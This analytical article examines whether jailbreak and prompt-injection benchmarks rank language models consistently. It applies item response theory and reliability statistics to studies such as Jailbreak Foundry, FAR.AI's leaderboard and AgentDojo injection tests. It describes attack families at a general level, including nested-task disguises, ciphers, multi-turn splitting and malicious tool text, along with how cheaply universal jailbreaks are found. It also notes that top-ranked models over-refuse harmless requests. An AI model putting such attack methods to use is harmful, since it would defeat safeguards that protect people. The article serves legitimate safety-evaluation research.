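### Thirty attacks and a hidden weakness

Three attacks are a small sample of published methods. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn jailbreak papers into working code, then ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same goals and judge. Under the original papers' test conditions, the reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. Each attack kept its usual number of attempts, so some attacks got more attempts than others.

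The 30 attacks succeeded against OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B an average of 9% of the time, and half of them never succeeded. But one attack, Mousetrap, succeeded 82% of the time, and another, RTS, 51%. Both hide the request inside a larger task that the model has to work through. Testers who picked six of the 30 attacks at random would have a 63% chance of missing both.

Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo had an average success rate of 79%, and the most successful attack reached 100%. GPT-OSS-120B's average was about 70 points lower, but its highest rate was only 18 points lower. GPT-OSS-120B ranks as safer on both measures, but an attacker who knew about Mousetrap would find the two models much more alike than the averages suggest.

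GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 swap ranks depending on how an attack searches for a successful prompt. Attacks that generate many independent variations succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4 and 51% on GPT-5.1. Attacks that revise their prompts after reading the model's responses succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4 and 27% on GPT-5.1. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback is more useful against models whose refusals reveal more. But the two groups of attacks also use different methods of disguise, so feedback may not be the only cause.

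### How closely do individual attacks agree?

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models and published every success rate. Based on their figures, the model rankings under any two attacks have an average Spearman's rho of 0.49. The lowest is −0.03, between the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker and CipherChat, which writes requests in cipher. The highest is 0.85, between DrAttack, which splits a request into parts, and PAP, which uses persuasion.

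Individual attacks can give very misleading rankings. ReNeLLM, which disguises the request as an ordinary task, never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max but succeeded 69% of the time against o1-mini. But averaged over all 13 attacks, o1-mini was the most robust of the ten models, with an attack success rate of 17%, compared with 35% for Qwen2.5-Max.

Averaging over many attacks makes the broad ranking much more stable. The models fall into three groups by average success rate:

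| Group | Models | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most vulnerable | Mistral 7B, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Qwen2.5 7B | 57% to 62% |
| Middle | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-Max | 35% to 42% |
| Most robust | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1-mini | 17% to 24% |

Leaving out any one attack never moves a model into another group, and o1-mini stays first. The order within a group is less stable. Mistral 7B has the highest average success rate but drops to fourth without CipherChat, because four models are then very close together.

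Among the five most vulnerable models, the average rho between two attacks is about −0.07, so the ranking under one attack doesn't predict the ranking under another. The models' averages across attacks are almost the same, which leaves little overall difference to rank them by, but they still differ greatly under particular attacks. CipherChat, for example, succeeded 68% of the time on Mistral 7B and less than 10% on GPT-3.5-Turbo. A buyer worried about one kind of attack could therefore have good reason to prefer one of these models, despite their similar averages.

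### Single messages and conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared multi-turn attacks with single messages on 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single messages and an average of about 466 attacks within longer conversations. Both work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that models need more protection.

| Model | Single-message success | Multi-turn success |
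|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast looked equally vulnerable to single messages, but in conversation Nova was the most robust model and Grok the least. Across all 15 models, the rates and ranges in the report imply a Spearman's rho between 0.29 and 0.68 for the single-message and conversation rankings. The rankings are therefore related, but a buyer could not safely use one in place of the other.

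Multi-turn attacks did much worse than single-turn attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models, so the number of turns can't be the whole explanation. A multi-turn attacker can always begin with the message that a single-turn attacker would have sent, so with the same goals and techniques it should succeed at least as often. The two tests must also differ in their goals, their techniques or how they count successes. Conley and Chang chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, and a different selection could change both rankings.

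The multi-turn figures are also less precise than the number of attacks suggests. The attacks came from 1,456 conversations, fewer than 100 per model, and attempts within a conversation are unlikely to be independent. This makes the order of the five Claude models, which range from 11% to 16%, very uncertain, though it would not explain a gap between 8% and 88%.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller test. Four open-weight models resisted all 100 single-turn attacks, which left them tied. When the attacker split each request over four turns, the attacks succeeded 5% of the time against OLMo, 21% against Gemma, 35% against Qwen and 76% against DeepSeek-R1, even with a monitor watching the conversation.

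In Xu and colleagues' table, the ranking under ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, has a rank correlation (rho) of 0.50 with the average of the other 12 attacks. For CipherChat, which needs only one message, the correlation with the average of the rest is 0.31. Both multi-turn attacks and unusual single-turn attacks can therefore produce an unusual ranking.

Combining multi-turn results from different studies would not show whether rankings hold when the kind of attack changes. *EvalSafetyGap* avoids comparing published success rates because the studies differ in their goals, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that researchers report the maximum number of turns, whether each trial starts a new conversation, and whether one harmful response is enough to count as a success.

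### Which comparisons survive?

Models whose average attack success rates are far apart usually keep their order when the attack changes. Pairing each of Xu and colleagues' five most vulnerable models with each of their three most robust gives 15 pairs, or 195 comparisons across the 13 attacks. In 185 of these (95%), the attack succeeded less often against the model from the robust group. Five of the ten exceptions came from CipherChat. The most robust model, o1-mini, did better than all five vulnerable models under every attack.

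Comparisons within the robust group are much less dependable. Six of the 13 attacks succeeded less often against either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash than against o1-mini. Someone choosing among these three would need to know which attacks to expect. Even a large gap may not hold under other attacks if it was measured with only one kind, as Nova 2 Lite's results show.

Whether a hardened model is safer than the original can depend on the kind of attack. Safety training made Qwen3 4B more resistant to rewriting but less resistant to gradient search. In Xu and colleagues' tests, however, training with circuit breakers reduced the success rates of all 13 attacks on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, by 23% to 100% of the original rate. Stronger adaptive attacks can erase such an advantage. Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers on every goal.

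Xu and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with a safety reminder in the system prompt, and the ranking changed more with the model than with the attack. On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers reduced attackers' success rate more under all 13 attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the reminder worked better under 11, with one tie. They suggest that a reminder depends on the safety training a model already has, which is weaker in Mistral. Testing many attacks on only one of the models would have given a consistent ranking that did not apply to the other.

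Reporting results separately for each kind of attack can make these differences visible. The industry consortium MLCommons takes this approach in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which classifies published attacks by how they get past a model's safeguards and aims to include at least one of each type. Separate results could reveal a weakness like GPT-OSS-120B's, which an average hides, but only if the benchmark includes an attack that exploits it. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret so that developers can't train on them.

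## Do all attacks measure one underlying robustness?

If every attack tested the same underlying robustness, changing the attacks would change the models' scores but not their ranking. Two exams with different questions should ideally rank students in the same order too, and educational testing has a theory of when they will.

### A robustness for each model and a strength for each attack

In item response theory, each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, applies the theory to attacks. Each model *m* has a robustness θ and each attack *a* has a strength *b*. The probability that the attack succeeds is

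$$P_{ma}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_a(b_a-\theta_m)}}$$

The positive number α, called discrimination, sets how sharply the attack separates robust models from weak ones. If α is the same for every attack, this is the Rasch model, the simplest version of the theory. Panfilov and colleagues' curve for attackers and targets has the same shape, with exam scores in place of strength and robustness.

Suppose model A has a robustness of 1, model B has a robustness of 0, and α is 1 for every attack.

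| Attack strength | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.09% | 0.25% |
| −1 | 12% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 95% |
| 8 | 99.91% | 99.97% |

A measures as safer under every attack, but a test with 100 goals would probably show a tie at 0% for the weakest attack and at 100% for the strongest.

If each attack's success rate always falls as one shared robustness rises, the more robust of two models has the lower rate under every attack, whatever the exact shape of each attack's curve. Averaging the attacks' rates or taking the highest preserves this order, so only sampling error and ties can make two rankings differ.

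If two attacks rank models in opposite orders, and the reversal is too large to be due to chance, no single kind of robustness can describe the models. For example, safety training made Qwen3 4B harder to break by rewriting but easier to break by gradient search. Agreement between attacks is weaker evidence that there is only one kind, because models can have several separate kinds of robustness and still rank in the same order on all of them, for instance if some developers spend more on every defence.

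An extra dimension may also reflect something other than robustness. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this with reasoning questions in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers out of 5,761. Yet on one set of multiple-choice questions, one version did about 30 points better when the correct answer was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. These gaps reflect a preference for certain letters rather than reasoning skill. In a jailbreak test, a judge that misreads one model's responses to one attack could similarly produce a reversal.

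### How many attacks are enough?

Item response theory can show that one dimension is too few, but testers also need to know how much the other dimensions matter. For this they can split each score into parts:

$$X_{ma}=\mu+M_m+A_a+I_{ma}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *M* is how far a model's average lies from it, and *A* is how far an attack's average lies from it. The interaction *I* is what remains, such as one model's weakness to one attack. The variances of *M*, *A* and *I* are called variance components.

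An attack that raises every model's score by the same amount leaves the models' ranking unchanged, but an interaction, where an attack affects some models more than others, can change it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, makes the same distinction between errors that shift all scores together and errors that change the order.

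If testers average *n* attacks, the interactions partly cancel out. The reliability of the average is

$$R_n=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_I^2/n}$$

where σ² with the subscript *M* is the variance between models and with *I* the variance of the interactions. Reliability is also roughly the correlation to expect between two ensembles that each contain *n* attacks chosen independently from the same population. If the two variances are equal, it rises quickly:

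| Attacks in the ensemble | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.97 |

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives the same formula for a panel of raters and treats 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individual models. Reaching 0.80 would take four attacks if the interaction variance equaled the model variance, and twelve if it were three times as large.

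Testing more goals reduces sampling error but doesn't solve this problem. One attack run on 10,000 goals still has a reliability of at most 0.50 when the variances are equal. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly concludes that adding questions to a benchmark scored by a language model doesn't reduce some of the error. It also runs each combination three times, because with a single run an interaction looks the same as chance.

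### Reliability depends on which models are compared

Attacks that rank one group of models reliably can fail to rank another. Xu and colleagues' 13 attacks had an average rank correlation of 0.49 with each other across ten models. If we treat that as the reliability of one attack, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.85 for the average of six attacks and 0.93 for all 13. Among the five most vulnerable models, however, the average correlation was slightly negative. The estimated variance between those models is therefore zero, and averaging more attacks would not produce a meaningful order.

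This also helps explain the 0.94 correlation between plain requests and the six-attack ensemble. For one attack to correlate at 0.94 with the average of six others, the model variance must be about nine times the interaction variance, which is plausible given how widely those models varied. If the models' average scores had been spread only a third as widely, with the same interactions, the two variances would have been about equal and the expected correlation would have been about 0.65. These figures are rough because the ensemble used the union rule rather than an average, and the 0.94 is a rank correlation.

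### Nobody draws attacks at random

The formula assumes that testers choose attacks at random from all the attacks that matter. In generalizability theory, the branch of statistics the formula comes from, this set is called the universe of admissible observations. No list of such attacks exists. Researchers include GCG and PAIR because they are well known and have public code, and nobody can sample attacks that have not been invented yet.

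One consequence is that an ensemble may contain fewer independent attacks than it appears to. Suppose attacks fall into families, and a model that is weak against one member of a family tends to be weak against the others. With *n* attacks spread evenly over *f* families, the reliability becomes

$$R=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_F^2/f+\sigma_W^2/n}$$

where *F* marks the interactions that a whole family shares and *W* those peculiar to one attack. If the total interaction variance equals the model variance and half of it is shared within families, thirty attacks from three families have a reliability of 0.85. Six unrelated attacks would do about as well. Adding more members of the same three families could never raise it above 0.86.

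A missing family of attacks is a worse problem. If an ensemble contains only single-turn attacks, adding more of them gives a more precise estimate of robustness to single-turn attacks but no information about long conversations. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI evaluation in general. Averaging reduces error from conditions that vary at random within a test, but not error from a choice that stays fixed throughout.

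### Evidence for a shared factor

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) fitted a Rasch model to jailbreak results from 79 models. Their 2,622 prompts were the final messages of multi-turn attacks, sent as single messages. They estimated the prompts' difficulty on 50 models, then tried to predict the overall attack success rate on each of the other 29 from a few of its responses.

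With five prompts, the Rasch prediction was off by an average of 12.5 percentage points. Combining it with the raw success rate on those prompts and data on which models gave similar responses cut the error to 10.8 points. With ten prompts, a related method that didn't use the Rasch model scored 0.84 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of the models, on a scale where perfect identification scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.25.

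These results are consistent with a strong shared factor, but they are a weak test of it. The few prompts and the full set came from the same source, so a random sample would predict the total fairly well even if robustness had many dimensions. A better test would be to estimate robustness from one kind of attack and use that estimate to predict the success of another kind.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, covered 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Robustness estimates from HarmBench had a correlation of 0.89 with those from SORRY-Bench, which uses a different set of harmful requests and a different judge. On either benchmark, about ten requests, each chosen based on the model's earlier responses, were enough to produce a ranking that had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full ranking. For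 plain requests of this kind, one dimension seems to describe the models quite well.

That dimension may reflect general caution more than resistance to attack. The models that did better on the two benchmarks also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful (benchmark performance had correlations of between −0.67 and −0.77 with correct answers to those requests). Helm and colleagues similarly found that responses to harmless prompts predicted jailbreak success about as well as responses to a typical category of harmful prompts. A model that refuses almost everything would rank well under almost any attack, so a model can rank consistently well and still be a poor choice.

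### Evidence for separate weaknesses

Across all eight benchmarks, a single factor explained only 47% of the variance in the models' estimated abilities. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

Attacks disagree less than the low figure for one factor suggests, because some of the benchmarks test truthfulness or unnecessary refusals rather than resistance to attacks. The third factor may also partly reflect how responses were scored. It consists mainly of AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching phrases. AdvBench contains harmful requests, so one might have expected it to group with HarmBench.

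Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calculated a reliability of 0.25 for a combined safety score over four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The study tested only six models, so the 95% interval is wide (0 to 0.88) and compatible with almost any answer. The study also used no jailbreaks.

The most direct evidence comes from prompt injection. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that use software tools. An agent reads a description of each tool before using it and reads the tool's output afterwards. The researchers put the same malicious text in either the description or the output and kept everything else the same. Changing the text's location reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models (45%), compared with the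 roughly 50% expected from two unrelated rankings.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash show the largest contrast. The table gives the attack success rates in AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | GPT-4.1, output | Gemini 3 Flash, output | GPT-4.1, description | Gemini 3 Flash, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 57.8% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 77.8% |
| Slack | 96.0% | 20.0% | 4.0% | 98.1% |
| Travel | 48.6% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 69.0% |
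| Workspace | 17.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 53.6% |

In all four groups, GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable when the text was in the output, and Gemini was more vulnerable when it was in the description. A single underlying robustness could not produce this pattern. Across all 13 models, a test for an interaction between model and location gave a statistic of 1,036, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

Five of the models were tested with 403 attacks in each location and the other eight with 175, so the comparisons between models are not perfectly matched. But each model was tested with the same attacks in both locations. An easier set of attacks should have lowered a model's score in both, so this could not explain a reversal.

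The published averages give a correlation of −0.12 between the two locations, which implies no shared robustness. Much of this result comes from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, which were far more vulnerable to attacks in descriptions than in outputs. Without them, the correlation is 0.41 and the reliability of a test in one location is 0.39. Leaving out models after seeing their results is hard to justify, but it shows that among the other 11, those more robust in one location tend to be somewhat more robust in the other.

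Each model's separate weaknesses are fairly stable across groups of tasks. For each model, Sakib and colleagues used three groups of tasks to predict which location would be more dangerous in the fourth, and they were right 77% of the time. Knowing which location was worse for some developers' models did not help in the same way to predict which was worse for another developer's.

Jailbreaks that disguise requests in different ways show a similar pattern. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, attacks that wrote the request as code or another formal structure succeeded an average of 65% of the time against GPT-5.1, while those that scrambled the request and had the model reconstruct it succeeded 26% of the time. The formal attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B, which was most vulnerable to one of the reconstruction attacks. One attack succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1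 and never against GPT-OSS-120B. These results support designing an ensemble to cover families of attacks rather than individual attacks.

### Why do attacks transfer between models?

An attack developed on one model often works on another, which suggests that models share weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated why attacks transfer in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each prompt from 20 open-weight models.

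They also measured how similarly two models represent text internally. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest internal representations in each model, then checked how much the two sets overlapped. Attack prompts that worked well on one model were more likely to work on another if the two models were similar. Attacks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, but no very similar pair had low transfer.

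The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of those, and three were closely related versions of Llama 70B, which could explain much of the result. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained one model to imitate another's responses to harmless requests, using three pairs of models from different families. This made the models' internal representations more alike and made jailbreaks transfer better, even though the imitating model had seen none of the other's responses to harmful requests. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and that similar models share these flaws. Imitation training probably changes other things too, so the representations may not be the only cause.

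Shared flaws don't guarantee that models keep the same robustness ranking from one attack to the next. Suppose one attack succeeds 80% of the time on model X and 70% on model Y, while another succeeds 20% of the time on X and 30% on Y. The first attack is much stronger on both models, so the attacks' order of strength transfers from one model to the other. But the models' ranking reverses, with Y more robust against the first attack and X more robust against the second.

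If similar models share flaws, they should also share many of their interactions with particular attacks, as Chang and colleagues' 150 small models did. Defences follow the same pattern. Helm and colleagues chose a refusal example that worked well on one model and added it to other models' prompts. The example reduced successful attacks more on models whose ordinary responses resembled the first model's.

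Different attacks may still exploit different flaws. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a jailbreak would succeed. The researchers trained the probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training. This fits the evidence on transfer between models, because two models can share a flaw that only one kind of attack exploits.

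## Why do published safety rankings differ?

Grok 4 was the most secure reasoning model on b3, a test of how well AI agents withstand planted attacks, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it came last on two other benchmarks, which test whether models help with harmful requests. The scores on those two benchmarks come from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same benchmarks on many companies' models, as collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025).

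| Model | HarmBench | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two HELM benchmarks rank these six models almost identically (rho = 0.94), so a different list of harmful requests can't explain Grok 4's first place on b3. Attackers in b3 mostly have other goals, such as extracting an agent's confidential instructions or getting it to output a phishing link. A model could resist these attacks and still answer questions about weapons. If Grok 4 is such a model, both rankings are accurate but measure different weaknesses.

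Averaging can also hide a weakness. HELM averages HarmBench with four other tests, on which all six models score at least 0.92. The gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 is 58 points on HarmBench but only 14 in the combined score.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested newer models for FAR.AI's leaderboard in June and July 2026. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, 21 add context or pressure, 17 disguise the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

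These techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. All the attacks were static. A follow-up message could extend the conversation, but its wording didn't depend on the model's reply.

The 360 goals are split equally among five subjects: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are technical requests that would be harmful whatever the stated purpose, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. Language models wrote most of the goals, and outside specialists reviewed the technical half.

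Testing every combination on every goal would have taken too many runs, so the researchers tested in three stages, separately for each model and subject. A combination first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 goals in the subject and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

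| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The 75% bar is stricter than it looks because the automated judge misses many successes. On 600 responses labelled by people, it missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those rates held throughout, a jailbreak that actually worked on 75% of goals would score about 58%, and it would have to work on about 98% to score 75%.

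In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 real successes, so a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average. This may help explain why random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models. But the miss rate can't be the same for every jailbreak, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The labelled sample also contained a deliberately high share of flagged responses, so the miss rate in the full test may differ.

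These errors probably don't affect the order of the two weaker models, because the judge missed similar shares of successful attacks on both, 24.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. Its miss rate on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is unknown because people found no successful attacks among 200 responses from those models.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The researchers spent an average of $58 on random combinations for each universal jailbreak they found against Grok 4.5, and $278 for each one against Gemini 3.1 Pro. That implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

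Real attackers may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on 8 goals. Any that succeeds on at least 4 then gets a full test of 103 attempts, including the first 8. A test of that size will usually distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

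$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\bigl[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\bigr]\times\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\times R$$

Here *c̄* is the average price of an attempt, *s̄* is the average chance that a combination passes the first screen, and *V* is the number of combinations. Each *w*ᵥ is the chance that combination *v* passes both tests, so the fraction is the average number of combinations the attacker works through. *R* corrects for near-duplicates. Ten working combinations built on one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated ones, so near-duplicates push *R* above 1 and raise the cost.

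Suppose each attempt costs five cents, 5% of combinations pass the screen, one in 50 passes both tests, and *R* is 1.2. The attacker then makes an average of 12.75 attempts per combination, at a cost of about 64 cents, and tries an average of 50 combinations. With the correction for duplicates, the expected total cost is about $38.

When no combination works, the sum of the *w*ᵥ is close to zero and the estimated number of attempts an attacker needs becomes infinite. The researchers then replace the sum with 3, based on the statistical "rule of three": if none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work in the whole pool. An attacker would therefore need at least 334 attempts on average.

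The resulting $14,200 is a lower limit, with 95% confidence, on the *average* cost of finding a jailbreak, though FAR.AI describes it, with the same confidence, as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have nearly a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak for $1,420. The limit also applies only to random combinations of these 67 techniques.

The bound has another problem. The researchers also calculated costs for an attacker who skips the screen and runs the full test on every combination. The table shows the costs for both attackers.

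| Subject | Grok 4.5, screening first | Grok 4.5, full test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

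The bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200 in every subject and for both attackers, so FAR.AI seems to have applied one common ceiling. The formula should give the two attackers very different bounds. If almost nothing passes the screen, an attacker who screens makes 8 attempts per combination instead of 103, and so spends about one-thirteenth as much. The bound should also depend on each model's prices.

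If that ceiling applies to the attacker who skips the screen, it should be compared with the full-test costs. The two leading models would then cost at least 2 to 20 times as much to break as the other two, depending on the model and subject, compared with FAR.AI's headline figure of over 100 times. The ranking of the models would stay the same.

The choice of cost measure can also change which subject looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyberattacks as Grok 4.5's cheapest subject, at $24, but in the table they are the most expensive of the four subjects in which anything worked. The $24 appears to be the simple average per jailbreak found. Many of those jailbreaks may have been near-duplicates or only just above 75%, which would raise the cost of finding the first one but leave the average low.

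### How stable is FAR.AI's order?

Grok 4.5's last place is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% intervals for the share of random combinations that were universal are 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. The order also stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the 75% threshold and several other settings in the cost estimate, but they didn't vary the attacks.

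The evidence on how changing the attacks affects results is a correlation of 0.93 between random and expert combinations. It covers ten pairs of model and subject, all from Grok and Gemini, so it shows that the two searches found the same subjects weak on those two models. It does not cover Claude or GPT. Both searches also used the same 67 techniques, so they could have missed the same weaknesses.

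The leaderboard also does not separate the top two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which tied at zero. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored zero too, so the test could not have detected an improvement from one generation to the next. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model is expensive, but they acknowledged that such attacks can be especially effective where static ones stop working. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. An earlier red-team study found weaknesses in both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, mostly with adaptive attacks.

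A model with a perfect result can also fail when the bar for a successful attack is lower. In November 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described tests in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. A universal jailbreak, by contrast, has to work on 54 of 72 goals, so a model with no universal jailbreak may still fail on some of them.

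Other tests of harmful requests support FAR.AI's broad order. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 entered the company's CASI leaderboard at the top in August 2026 and Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom. F5 sells security products, but that gives it no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over xAI. The 2025 HELM scores also put OpenAI and Anthropic first, Google in the middle and xAI last. The b3 ranking is the exception, and it tests a different kind of attack.

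FAR.AI promised to add new models as they appeared, but its announcement still described the same four on 11 November 2026, when three of the companies had already released newer flagships. For current models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is more useful. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks get help with chemical or biological weapons. It has results for 54 models, including these three from November:

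| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's. But all three were more vulnerable on biological weapons than on chemical ones, while biology was the safest subject in FAR.AI's test. The tests covered different models, so the companies may have changed their safeguards. The high miss rate of FAR.AI's judge in biology could be another reason.

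### The same name, a different model

Two leaderboards can differ because they tested different versions of a model. Neither search found a universal biological jailbreak on Grok 4.5, while the expert found ten on Grok 4.3. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A test of biology alone would therefore have shown an improvement that a test of all five subjects did not.

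Settings can matter as much as versions. Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off under otherwise identical conditions. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time with reasoning off and 43% with it on, a larger gap than the one between many companies' models. Timm and colleagues ran most models at high reasoning levels, but screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level. They expected more reasoning to make models harder to jailbreak, so the medium level should have helped the attacker against these two leading models.

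Companies also run a model with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic sells one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while approved organisations can use Mythos. A leaderboard that lists Fable therefore ranks the model together with its safeguards, and its result may not apply to Mythos.

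SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much measured safety can depend on which version of a model is tested. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined one model checkpoint with several sets of safeguards. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. GPT-6.2 Astra would have ranked very low on this task if only the early variant had been tested, but first or tied for first if the finished product had been tested.

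Safeguards can also change after release. Claude Fable 5 returned to the market on 1 July 2026 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this classifier blocks the jailbreak that led to US export controls on the model in over 99% of cases. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its result applies to the model with the new classifier. A test in June could have found weaknesses that no longer existed in July.

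Rankings can differ because developers sometimes change a model without renaming it or announcing the change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeats 542 biology prompts on a range of models. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57%, while most other models' scores stayed flat. Leaderboards therefore need to list the date of each test as well as the model's name.

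### Can companies' own figures be compared?

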